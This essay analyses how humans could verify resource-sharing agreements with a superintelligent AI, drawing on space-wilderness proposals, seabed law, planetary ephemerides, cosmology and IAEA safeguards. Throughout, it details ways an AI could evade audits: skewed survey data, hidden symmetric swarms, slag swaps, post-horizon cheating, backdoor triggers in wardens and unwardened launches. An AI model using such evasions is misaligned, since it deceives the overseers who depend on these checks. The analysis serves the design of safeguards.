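In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), Elvis, an astrophysicist, and Milligan, a philosopher, propose that as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. They had human mining companies in mind, but their rule would work equally well as a cap on an AI.

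"Exploitable" matter excludes the Sun, and might exclude Jupiter if lifting matter out of its deep gravity well proves impractical. That leaves the other planets with their atmospheres, moons and rings, plus the asteroids and comets. Elvis and Milligan borrow their idea of wilderness from the US Wilderness Act of 1964, which allows people to visit a place but not to stay. Scientists could study the reserved bodies, but nobody could mine them. The limit applies to the total, so miners could use up one asteroid if they left enough others alone.

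The reason for choosing one-eighth is arithmetic. Anything that grows by a fixed percentage a year doubles in a fixed time T. If the economy has used a fraction F of its resources, the time left before it runs out is

T log₂(1/F).

When F is one-eighth, three doublings remain, taking the economy to a quarter, a half, and then everything. Elvis and Milligan call the one-eighth mark a "tripwire". They argue that people judge exponential growth badly and tend to notice a limit only in the last few doublings, when powerful interests already depend on further growth. They chose not to set it earlier, at a sixteenth or a thirty-second, because a small error in the growth rate would then cause a large error in the predicted date, and the people giving the warning could be accused of crying wolf.

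Elvis and Milligan use iron as their worked example. World iron production rose about a thousandfold between 1800 and 1994, which is ten doublings of about 20 years each, or growth of 3.5 percent a year. If the asteroid belt has the same proportion of iron as Earth, about 30 percent, an eighth of its iron is more than a million times the 82 billion tonnes in Earth's known reserves. They give the belt's mass as half a percent of Earth's, but the tonnage they calculate with is a tenth of that, close to Pitjeva and Pitjev's measurement. With the measured mass, an eighth of the belt's iron is still about 1.1 million times the known reserves, or about 440,000 times without the four largest asteroids, whose metal is harder to reach.

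A millionfold increase takes only about 20 doublings. If iron use grew by 3.5 percent a year from today's level, it would reach an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron in about 400 years and exhaust the iron 60 years later. By Pitjeva and Pitjev's mass estimates, adding the whole Kuiper belt would allow fewer than six more doublings, which would take only a little over a century.

| Growth | Doubling time | From one-eighth to exhaustion |
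|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 60 years |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 3 months |

The last row, which is not from Elvis and Milligan, shows why their fraction suits a human economy better than an automated one. They wanted to give a society time to change its habits, but if an AI's industry doubled every month, their limit would leave three months. Giving 60 years' notice at that rate would require limiting use to far less than a single atom.

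One of the weaknesses Elvis and Milligan discuss in their own proposal is what they call the measurement problem. They would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons and by mass in the asteroid belt, which gives miners a reason to argue for whichever measure suits them. Helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, lies near the surface of bodies such as the Moon, so a company could strip a large part of the surface and still report that it had taken almost none of the mass. Elvis and Milligan would also let people trade between regions, so that 75 percent use in one place and 25 percent in a comparable place would count as 50 percent overall. Trading invites cheating too, and they mention reports that factories produced greenhouse gases to earn carbon credits. They accept these imperfections because they want only a rough warning, which does not require precise accounts. An agreement with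 an AI that looked for loopholes would need more precise ones.

A wider criticism is that the precedents for protecting wilderness in space are not precedents for restraining a party stronger than all the others. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a "conservationist paradigm" whose supporters cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that their standards are feasible. It also points out that this approach protects whole planets and moons. The one-eighth principle largely avoids this by protecting a total, but it relies on the same precedents. The Wilderness Act works because a government can punish people who break it, and the Antarctic Treaty binds states that can retaliate against one another.

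Elvis and Milligan also say the principle might reasonably lapse if growth stopped being exponential, or if the economy gained a reliable way to halt growth at will. A superintelligence could plausibly claim that it could stop at any time. The principle also limits what the AI may take but gives humans nothing they could use, because the reserved seven-eighths belongs to nobody in particular.

### Dividing with a party that knows more

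Applying any such fraction requires an inventory. Elvis and Milligan estimate that at the present rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the solar system's nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years. A superintelligence with its own probes would soon know much more than humans about what each body contains.

International law already has a rule for dividing resources with a better-informed party. It applies to the deep seabed beyond national waters, where rocks called polymetallic nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under Annex III, Article 8 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an applicant for a mining site must propose an area big enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority, which manages these minerals, gives one part to the applicant and reserves the other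 for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company.

This resembles how two children share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter doesn't know which piece will be left, so is safest making them equal, and the chooser can take whichever looks better. Each gets at least half by their own reckoning, and no parent has to measure the cake.

The seabed rule adds a safeguard by requiring the applicant to hand over its survey data. A commission of experts uses the data to check that the halves are equal and recommends which one to reserve. The International Seabed Authority (2024) reports that 12 contractors had contributed 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule fields to the reserve. It had allocated about 502,000 square kilometres of this to seven contractors sponsored by developing countries, namely Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands,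 China and Jamaica. However, the contracts were for exploration, and only mining would show whether the halves were truly equal.

The data were often too poor to tell. Contractors had taken samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some areas and up to 100 kilometres apart in others, and they used different chemical tests and sonar equipment. An outside firm hired in 2001 estimated that the reserved areas held 5,400 million tons of metal, but the samples were too sparse for it to classify the deposits by the mining industry's usual standards. A review in 2018 again found the data inadequate. Even the area still in the bank is unclear, since the brief gives it as about 839,000 square kilometres in one place and 963,000 in another.

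Applicants for two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, had trouble collecting enough data to identify two sites of equal value. The Authority's council therefore let them offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust contractors took this option. The fourth, Russia's environment ministry, gave up an area of 3,000 square kilometres.

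Cutting and choosing fails when only the cutter knows what the pieces are worth. An AI might divide a group of asteroids into two lots that human surveys value about equally, while knowing that lot A holds 90 percent of the value. If it releases only the survey results that make lot B look slightly richer, humans will choose B. Handing over the data helps only if the data are accurate and complete, and the Authority's experts had little besides an applicant's own surveys to check its figures against.

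Humans can do better by tossing a coin for the AI's two lots instead of choosing between them. If the lots are worth 90 and 10 percent of the total, humans receive each half the time, for an average of 50 percent. The average is half however the AI cuts, by the humans' measure of value as well as the AI's. A single toss is still dangerous, because humans might need more than 10 percent to live. If the AI made 100 pairs of lots, each split 90 to 10, and humans tossed a coin for each pair, their total share would typically come within about four percentage points of half. For a smaller share, such as 1 percent, the AI could divide each region into 100 lots and humans could draw one at random from each region.

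The AI must not be able to predict or influence the coin toss, which might be hard to arrange. The method also assumes that each lot is worth something on its own. Whoever won the orbits closest to the Sun could shade everyone farther out, so a fair draw of orbits could still leave humans without sunlight. The AI could also leave its best discoveries out of the division, much as a seabed applicant decides which area to apply for. The plan to split the universe with an honourable AI would face all these problems on a much larger scale, and it has no rule about who cuts.

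### Weighing planets from a distance

Whatever the division, auditors would want to know whether matter was leaving the humans' part. They can weigh a planet by tracking something in orbit around it. For a small object on a circular orbit of radius a and period T,

GM = 4π²a³ / T²,

where M is the planet's mass and G the gravitational constant. Astronomers know the product GM much better than they know G, so they usually give a planet's mass as a fraction of the Sun's.

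Radio stations on Earth send a signal to a spacecraft, which sends it back. The delay gives the spacecraft's distance, and the change in frequency gives its speed along the line of sight. *Estimates of the change rate of solar mass and gravitational constant* (Pitjeva, Pitjev and colleagues, 2022) lists how closely its model of the planets' orbits fits such distances. The typical mismatch was 0.7 metres for NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft at Mercury, 1 to 1.5 metres for the Mars orbiters, and 11 to 20 metres for spacecraft at Jupiter and Saturn.

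Pulsar timing needs no spacecraft near the planet. A millisecond pulsar is a dead star that spins hundreds of times a second and sends a radio pulse toward Earth with each turn, as regularly as a good clock. To compare arrival times, astronomers correct for Earth's motion around the solar system's centre of mass. If they have Jupiter's mass wrong by δm, they put that centre in the wrong place, and the pulses arrive early or late by up to about

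δm × b / (c × M_S),

where b is Jupiter's distance from the centre, c the speed of light and M_S the Sun's mass. The error rises and falls over Jupiter's 12-year orbit. An error of 5 × 10^-11 of the Sun's mass shifts the pulses by about 130 billionths of a second, roughly the limit of what Caballero and colleagues could detect with five pulsars. The table converts their errors, and those from spacecraft, into kilograms.

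| Planet | Typical error from spacecraft, in kg | Typical error from pulsars, in kg |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.2 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Mars | 4 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Jupiter | 3.2 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^20 |
| Saturn | 1.6 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Neptune | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Pulsar timing measures Jupiter's mass almost as well as spacecraft do, but it does much worse for Mercury. It reveals little about Neptune, which takes 165 years to orbit the Sun, several times longer than anyone has timed these pulsars. Its advantage for an audit is that it uses radio telescopes on Earth, which humans could guard more easily than a probe orbiting a planet that the AI was mining. Caballero and colleagues also searched for bodies missing from the models and found none, though the search was 2 to 14 times less sensitive than their measurements of known planets.

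These errors are tiny fractions of the masses measured, but they amount to a lot of building material. Suppose an AI removed 1.2 × 10^16 kilograms from Mercury, equal to the error in the best measurement of its mass. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, half of that would make collectors that caught about 80 times as much sunlight as Earth receives. Their waste heat would be only about a third of the glow from the dust between the planets. Weighing Mercury would therefore reveal an AI taking the planet apart, but not one that had built a first swarm far larger than human industry. A camera orbiting Mercury would show the mines much sooner.

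Earth is easier to monitor, because stations can bounce laser pulses off reflectors on the Moon and follow its orbit closely. *Narrowing Down Sources of High-Frequency Gravitational Waves* (2026) quotes a result from decades of such measurements that Earth's GM changes by (2 ± 7) × 10^-13 of its value a year, which is consistent with no change. The uncertainty corresponds to about 4 billion tonnes a year. An AI that launched 19 tonnes a second from Earth would remove about 600 million tonnes a year, too little for this method to detect.

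### Weighing the Sun

The Sun is losing mass without anyone's help. Its light carries away 4.3 million tonnes a second, and the solar wind, a stream of particles from its outer atmosphere, probably takes another 1 to 4 million. As the Sun's pull weakens, the planets drift outward and slow down. The drift is too small to measure directly, but a slower planet falls further behind schedule on every orbit. If the Sun loses a fraction m of its mass each year, a planet that moves through an angle n each year falls behind after t years by

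n m t².

Over seven years, a loss of 6 × 10^-14 a year would put Mercury about 4.5 metres behind.

Genova, Mazarico and colleagues (2018), in *Solar system expansion and strong equivalence principle*, looked for this lag in seven years of MESSENGER data. Earlier researchers had fixed the orbit of either the spacecraft or the planet while solving for the other, so errors in the fixed orbit carried over into the solution. Genova and colleagues solved for both together and found that the Sun's GM changes by (−6.13 ± 1.47) × 10^-14 of its value each year. If G is constant, as general relativity assumes, the Sun is losing about 3.9 million tonnes a second.

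That is slightly less than the light alone should carry away, though the difference is within the error. Pitjeva and colleagues used planetary observations going back to 1913 and found a larger change, (−10.2 ± 1.4) × 10^-14 a year. The two results differ by about 2.6 million tonnes a second, which is more than either stated error. The choice of model for the other planets' orbits may explain much of this gap, since switching between three standard models moved Genova and colleagues' result by up to 3.14 × 10^-14 a year. For an audit, the gap is a fairer guide to the uncertainty than the stated errors.

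An AI could remove matter from the Sun slowly enough to go unnoticed and still benefit. If it took 2.6 million tonnes a second and fused the hydrogen, it would gain about 0.3 percent of the Sun's output, which is millions of times the power Earth receives in sunlight. Taking the Sun apart in 10,000 years would require removing matter more than two billion times faster, which nobody could miss. Auditors would have a better chance of detecting the slower removal from its waste heat than from the missing mass.

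The method works much less well for other bodies. According to Pitjeva and colleagues, a change in a planet's mass, even Jupiter's, affects the other planets' motion too weakly to detect at present. To monitor Jupiter, auditors would have to keep weighing it with orbiting spacecraft.

### Matter that stays nearby

All these measurements detect changes in gravitational pull, so an AI can defeat them by moving matter without changing the pull. A swarm spread evenly over a sphere attracts everything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at the centre. If the AI lifted matter out of the Sun and put it in such a swarm inside Mercury's orbit, Mercury's orbit would stay the same and the Sun would seem to have lost no mass. If it turned Mercury into a swarm at the same distance from the Sun, Mercury's regular tug on Venus and Earth would disappear, but the average pull on them toward the Sun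 would stay the same.

An uneven swarm would be detectable by its gravity, because a flat ring around the Sun's equator affects Mercury's orbit in the same way as a slight bulge in the Sun. *Does the Sun have a Dark Disk?* (Alves, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to look for unseen matter, by comparing the flattening of the Sun inferred from Mercury's orbit with the flattening measured by telescopes. In the standard units, the orbit gives about 2.27 × 10^-7, and one of the best optical measurements gives (1.46 ± 1.0) × 10^-7. By a simple estimate, a ring halfway between the Sun and Mercury would need less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass to account for a difference of 1 × 10^-7. Alves and colleagues think a ring or disc might explain the mismatch, but they acknowledge that undiscovered errors might too. The orbital figure comes from Genova and colleagues, whose stated error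 is probably about four times too small because their analysis treated Earth's orbit as perfectly known.

Farther out, uncertainty in the asteroids' masses makes it harder to measure unseen matter. *Relativistic effects and dark matter in the Solar system* (2013) found that any unseen matter spread out inside Saturn's orbit must weigh less than 7.9 × 10^-11 of the Sun's mass, or about 1.6 × 10^20 kilograms. That was less than the uncertainty in the asteroid belt's mass at the time. *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* (2023) reports that uncertain asteroid masses strongly affect direct searches of this kind, and that no such search has produced a conclusive measurement. An AI that ground up asteroids and spread the material around the belt would therefore be hard to detect from the planets' motion. The problem is worse in the Kuiper belt, where the uncertainty in total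 mass is about three-quarters of the mass of the entire asteroid belt.

Weighing also doesn't measure composition. An AI could take iron from an asteroid that belonged to humans and leave the same weight of slag. It could fill a planet's interior with machinery without changing the planet's mass or orbit. Auditors would have to drill to discover that the iron was gone. The machinery would be easier to find, because its heat would have to leave through the planet's surface.

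## Shares in other stars and galaxies

Radio signals cross the solar system in hours, so auditors can monitor Mercury or a swarm around the Sun with little delay. The delay becomes much longer when an AI settles other stars. Signals take more than four years to arrive from Alpha Centauri, about 26,000 years from the centre of the Milky Way, and about 2.5 million years from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

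Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would take only a few decades to build, but light from Andromeda takes more than two million years to reach Earth. An AI that broke a promise there could therefore enclose stars for that long before any sign of it reached Earth.

### The event horizon

News from much more distant galaxies may never reach Earth, because the universe is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies together in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is stretching faster and faster. Light that starts too far away will never get here.

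The event horizon is the distance beyond which light that sets out today will never reach us. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years, and *Cosmological horizons* (2025) calculates 16.59 ± 0.18 billion. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) points out that a signal sent from Earth today will also never reach anything beyond it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past this limit. We see them only by light they gave off long ago.

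Ord measures distances as they are today, so that the figures don't change as space grows. On this scale, light that sets out now can still cover

D = c ∫ dt / a(t) = 16.5 billion light years,

where the integral runs from now into the infinite future and a(t) is the scale of space relative to today.

Suppose a probe leaves now at close to the speed of light for a galaxy at distance d and breaks an agreement when it arrives. The probe, the news of the breach and Earth's response must each travel d, and the total distance they cover one after another cannot exceed D, the 16.5 billion light years within which galaxies are reachable. Earth can therefore learn of the breach only if d is less than D/2, about 8.2 billion light years, which Ord gives as the farthest anyone could travel and still return. A response can arrive only if d is less than D/3, or 5.5 billion light years. Since volume is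 proportional to the cube of distance, Earth could hear of such a breach in one eighth of the reachable galaxies and respond in one twenty-seventh.

A galaxy now 5 billion light years away is just close enough for a response to a breach to reach it. By Ord's equation for the growth of space, the AI's probe arrives after 6.1 billion years. News of the breach reaches Earth 15.9 billion years after the launch. The Sun will have burned out by then, so someone elsewhere in the Milky Way would have to be watching. If they respond at once, at nearly the speed of light, they arrive 41 billion years after the launch, when the AI has held the galaxy for 35 billion years.

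The table gives the same dates for other distances, in years after the launch.

| Distance today, in light years | Probe arrives | News reaches Earth | Response arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (Andromeda) | 2.5 million | 5 million | 7.5 million |
| 50 million (Virgo cluster) | 50 million | 100 million | 150 million |
| 5 billion | 6.1 billion | 15.9 billion | 41 billion |
| 7 billion | 9.3 billion | 32 billion | never |
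| 10 billion | 15.9 billion | never | never |

Signals that leave even a nearer galaxy after a certain date will never reach Earth, unless the galaxy is in the Local Group. If the AI kept its promise in a galaxy 5 billion light years away for the next 25 billion years and then broke it, people on Earth would never find out.

A telescope would not show that the date had passed. *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* explains that the image of a distant galaxy fades and freezes at a fixed age. A galaxy that was untouched when it crossed the horizon would keep looking untouched as it grew dimmer and redder, whatever the AI did there afterwards.

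An AI could take advantage of this by waiting. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the galaxy's light could no longer leave the region the civilisation would eventually settle. An AI that only needed to deceive observers in the Milky Way could start visible activity in each galaxy once that galaxy had crossed their horizon. It would lose the starlight given off in the meantime, but this loss would matter little to a patient AI that could release more of the energy in matter than stars do.

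These limits depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. *The expanding universe* (2017) explains that some other models have no event horizon, so anyone who waits long enough can see objects at any distance. The information they receive would still be millions or billions of years old.

### Four ways to define the share

An agreement could define humanity's share of the universe in several ways, some of which an observer in the Milky Way could confirm more fully than others.

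| Definition | Kind of promise | What a distant observer could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Named galaxies | floor | whether each galaxy looked untouched when its light set out |
| A volume around Earth | floor | whether there was visible building inside it when the light set out |
| A proportion of all matter settled | fraction | what humans hold nearby, but not the total |
| Shells released in stages | floor that rises | whether visible building in a shell began before its release date |

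If a treaty defines humanity's share as a list of galaxies, observers can measure that share without knowing what else the AI owns. But the Milky Way and Andromeda may merge, so a treaty that gave the Milky Way to humans and Andromeda to an AI would have to settle who would own the stars of the combined galaxy.

A sphere around Earth with a radius of 1,000 light years would be easier to monitor, because news from inside it would be at most 1,000 years old and humans could place their own instruments at the edge. A much larger sphere needs a more careful definition. Distances between groups of galaxies will double in about 11 billion years, so if the treaty fixed the radius at a billion light years, the sphere would by then contain only about an eighth of the galaxies it contains now. The parties could prevent this by letting the radius grow as space expands.

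A proportion of everything settled is the hardest to check. If an AI spreads out from Earth in every direction at speed v, light from its newest settlements has not arrived yet. Ignoring cosmic expansion, observers on Earth can see only this fraction of the volume it has settled:

1 / (1 + v/c)³.

If an AI expands at half the speed of light, observers at its starting point see about 30 percent of what it has settled. If it expands at close to the speed of light, they see about an eighth. At that higher speed, an AI that had promised humans 1 percent of everything it settled could give them 1 percent of what they could see, which would be about an eighth of what it owed them. Observers could estimate the rest by assuming that the AI had kept expanding at the same speed, but they could not measure it.

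The scheme to release space in shells 1,000 light years thick, from *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, would also let humans check one shell before they released the next. This would be slow. If settlers move at nearly the speed of light, news from the outer edge of shell number n returns 2,000n years after its release, so checking N shells in turn takes

1,000 × N(N + 1) years.

Releasing space as far as the other side of the Milky Way, about 75 shells away, would take 5.7 million years. Reaching Andromeda, about 2,500 shells away, would take more than 6 billion years, and by then about two-thirds of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach. If each release doubled the radius instead, Andromeda would open to settlers after about 10 million years. But each new shell would contain seven times as much space as all the earlier ones combined, so a breach in the newest shell could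 involve most of the space released so far.

### Energy use without a visible purpose

A telescope can measure the waste heat of a distant swarm, but even timely measurements would not show who owns the machines or what they are doing. The same heat could come from computers running human minds or from computers doing something no human wanted.

Forethought gives the example of two imaginary traders, Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to make hedonium, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From Earth, computers running hedonium would probably look much like computers running copies of Earl. If Earl learns that Andy has cheated, the news will be about 2 million years old, and Earl will have been making hedonium all that time.

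An AI that promised a galaxy "for human use" could cheat in the same way. People living there could send messages home, but if the AI controlled the transmitters, it could write the messages itself. A promise to leave certain stars untouched is easier to check than a promise to help humans around distant stars.

### A warden on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, which Forethought published in August 2026, would put the observer where the breach might happen. If settlers conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Forethought cites an observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. It concludes that anyone governing at these distances must prevent breaches locally, because punishment would come too late.

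The article develops the suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement that each colonising probe carry "a nightwatchman ASI" to protect other people's claims. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people, property and contracts. Forethought's version would also stop colonists from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or destroying the universe. It is uncertain whether anyone could destroy the universe. One speculative possibility is vacuum decay, in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all particles inside it.

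The warden would arrive with the colony's first machines and remain more powerful than anyone there. It would monitor the growth of industry and any new superintelligence that colonists built. Any such superintelligence would have to be aligned with the warden or too weak to interfere with it. Every probe that left the colony would have to carry a copy of the warden, so the rules would spread as fast as the settlers. The warden would also check how colonists used their computers and other resources. In Andromeda, it could examine Andy's programs directly and make him keep his side of the bargain.

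Any probe that could start a race for space would need a warden from the beginning, because a warden sent later might never catch up. Forethought would therefore consider delaying the first launches until people had thought carefully about the rules and knew more about the dangers.

Legitimate authorities could update the wardens later, for example when people voted for a new prohibition or scientists discovered a new way to cause a catastrophe. An update would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and wardens beyond the event horizon would never receive one. Forethought acknowledges that distant settlements will eventually lose contact. It expects few updates about new dangers, because humanity would probably have learned most of the relevant physics before leaving the solar system.

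The wardens would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. Ord estimates that between 10^21 and 10^23 stars are within reach. With one warden at each star, keeping the expected total even just below one would require each warden to have less than a one-in-10^21 chance of ever failing, or less than one in 10^23 on the higher estimate. Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is proved to meet a specification, might make such reliability possible.

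One of several objections Forethought raises to its own plan is lock-in, since a bad set of rules could last forever. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but colonists would be able to evade rules that are too narrow and rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Forethought thinks the plan may still involve close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

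Another objection is that identical wardens could share a fault. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1 percent chance that every warden is flawed. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible that all are flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10 percent. Using several designs is therefore safer against local harms, such as theft, but more dangerous if one colony could destroy the universe.

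The wardens might also have to watch every large industrial facility around every star. Forethought would accept less surveillance for minor offences such as tax evasion. It also suggests that wardens could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact. Disasters such as vacuum decay could then no longer spread between galaxies, but the wardens would not prevent suffering inside an isolated one. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that wardens would enforce only the narrow rules.

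### The inspection before launch

If the wardens worked as intended, nobody would need to watch distant galaxies for breaches. But humans could not recall a faulty warden from another galaxy in time, so before launch they would have to check that the design was sound, that every copy matched it, and that every probe had a warden.

Checking that each copy matches the approved program is the easy part. Humans could compare short digital fingerprints of the two, which would almost certainly differ if anyone had altered a single bit. They would need to control the computer that made the comparison. But matching fingerprints show only that the programs are the same, so the test would not detect a flaw copied from the original.

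Judging the original is much harder. An earlier paper, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a warden to keep the peace on Earth. Rival powers such as the United States and China would first agree on its duties. They would then need enough access to its development to confirm that its training followed the agreement and that nobody had added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The paper leaves open whether that much access is realistic, and assumes that developers already know how to build an AI they can trust. If the two countries could not agree on one system, each might build its own to oversee the other.

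Those safeguards suit parties of roughly equal ability. If a superintelligence designed the warden and humans inspected it, the superintelligence could choose a trigger that no human test would include, such as the pattern of stars visible from another galaxy. A trial in the solar system would give humans quick reports of the warden's behaviour, but a warden with such a trigger would pass.

Humans might do better to ask the superintelligence for a proof that the warden would always obey certain rules. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a simple program can do it, so humans could check the proof without understanding how the warden worked. The proof would cover only the rules as written, and only if the hardware behaved as the proof assumed. Nobody knows how to express "respect property" or "prevent torture" in mathematics. Conitzer argues in *What Would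 It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to follow the instructions. A rule that kept probes out of named galaxies would be easier to write precisely, though the warden would still have to recognise every kind of probe.

Humans would also have to stop uninspected launches by controlling everything that left the solar system, even though the AI might already control most of that system. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need only about six hours of the Sun's output, so an AI with a complete swarm could launch a fleet without wardens in less than a day, and the wardens could not catch up with it.

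The AI would also have to accept wardens in every colony that could overpower it, and it would have little reason to accept them once it no longer needed human permission to launch. Humans would have a better chance if they designed the wardens and set the launch rules while they could still stop every launch. But the wardens would have to be superintelligences that humans could trust, and humans who could build those would have much less need to bargain with an untrustworthy one.

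## Warning time and what a detected breach could change

Suppose auditors correctly find that the amount of sunlight reaching Earth has begun to decrease. The finding helps only if people still have time to respond and can do something that matters to the AI. Both conditions become less likely as the AI's industry grows.

### From the first sign to serious harm

If a swarm grows by repeated doubling, the warning time is

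t = T log₂(H/D),

where T is the doubling time, D the smallest dimming that auditors can detect and H the dimming that does serious harm. Light meters can detect a loss of about 0.1 percent. A loss of 10 percent would cool Earth's surface by about 7 degrees, unless the swarm's waste heat made up for it. H is then 100 times D, so the warning lasts about 6.6 doublings.

On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury, the swarm grows from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres in about 36 years, including five years to process the last material. That is about 55 doublings, or one every eight months on average. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* repeats a slower estimate from Forbes of 174 years to dismantle the planet, which would mean one doubling every 38 months if the swarm also doubled 55 times.

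| Doubling time | Example | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 38 months | Mercury dismantled in 174 years | 21 years |
| 8 months | Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule | 4.4 years |
| 1 month | a much faster automated industry | 6.6 months |

Auditors and governments would spend some of this time confirming the result and deciding what to do. Auditors might mistake a dimming of 0.1 percent for part of the solar cycle. If the dimming doubled every eight months, it would next reach 0.2 percent, which is more than the cycle can explain. If governments then took a year to agree on a response, they would have less than three years left before the harm. If the dimming doubled every month, the harm would come long before they agreed.

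Better instruments would add little warning time. A meter ten times as sensitive adds 3.3 doublings of warning, which is about two years if each doubling takes eight months but only three months if each takes one. Comparing measurements from the Sun's quietest years gives about that sensitivity, but the Sun reaches that minimum only once every 11 years.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, mined material takes five years to start producing power, which makes the problem worse. When the dimming reaches 0.1 percent, the material for the next five years of growth is already in space. Even if all mining stopped that day, the dimming would reach about 18 percent unless someone also stopped the factories. Weighing Mercury would give an earlier alarm. If auditors acted on a loss five times the error in the best measurement of its mass, they would have roughly 18 years before the dimming reached 10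 percent. They would need a spacecraft orbiting Mercury that could repeat the measurement often enough.

The formula does not cover a swarm with a gap for Earth's sunlight. If the AI kept the gap open by turning collectors edge-on, it could close the gap within hours by turning them back. Earth would go from full sunlight to darkness with no doublings in between.

### Nuclear safeguards as a model

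Nuclear inspectors already plan for both slow and sudden breaches. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It calls a series of small removals "protracted diversion" and a single large removal "abrupt diversion".

The IAEA measures both against a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The agency also estimates conversion times, meaning how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts:

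| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

These figures assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a critique of the system, explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors must therefore check material more often if a state could use it in a bomb sooner.

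Auditors could work out a significant quantity for a swarm in the same way. If a response takes a time R, they must detect the swarm before its dimming exceeds

H / 2^(R/T).

With a two-year response and eight-month doublings, this limit is 1.25 percent of the Sun's light, which a light meter would easily detect. With one-month doublings, it is about six billionths, which is about 170,000 times too small for the meter to detect, so auditors would have to count factories and launches instead.

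The IAEA's rule for spot checks would also be useful. If a store has N items and a cheat would have to tamper with at least k of them, inspectors who accept a chance β of missing the fraud should check

n = N(1 − β^(1/k))

items, rounded up. Suppose an agreement reserves 1,000 asteroids for humans and the AI secretly takes the iron from 20 of them. Inspectors who drilled 140 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the AI had emptied only one, they would have to drill 950. The method fails if the AI knows which asteroids they will visit and can refill those in time. The IAEA lists a similar trick, in which a state borrows material from another site for the length of an inspection.

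Monitoring would also produce false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts about a 1 percent chance that a statistical test will wrongly indicate missing material. A monthly test of sunlight with the same error rate would raise a false alarm about once every eight years. That would be acceptable if an alarm led to another measurement, but dangerous if it led to an attack.

All these methods carry over because they concern measurement. The IAEA also expects the risk of early detection to deter states, and this depends on what happens after detection. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that a government will not be deterred by the risk of discovery unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In simple terms, if p is the chance of detection, G the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss after detection, deterrence requires

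pL > (1 − p)G.

If L is zero, cheating pays even when detection is 99 percent certain.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's distinction between two military responses to a detected breach. Restorative measures return both sides to where they would have been without the agreement, so a violator risks little by cheating. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off, but the injured side has to pay for them and risk an arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would keep up even economic penalties, because they might care more about other policies.

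Iran is a recent test case. Inspectors visited its nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed some of them and Iran stopped the visits, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By November 2026, the IAEA could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. At the 60 percent enrichment reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, that is more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had been unable to check it for about 17 months, whereas the conversion time for a pure uranium compound is at most three weeks. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that satellites are no substitute for access on the ground.

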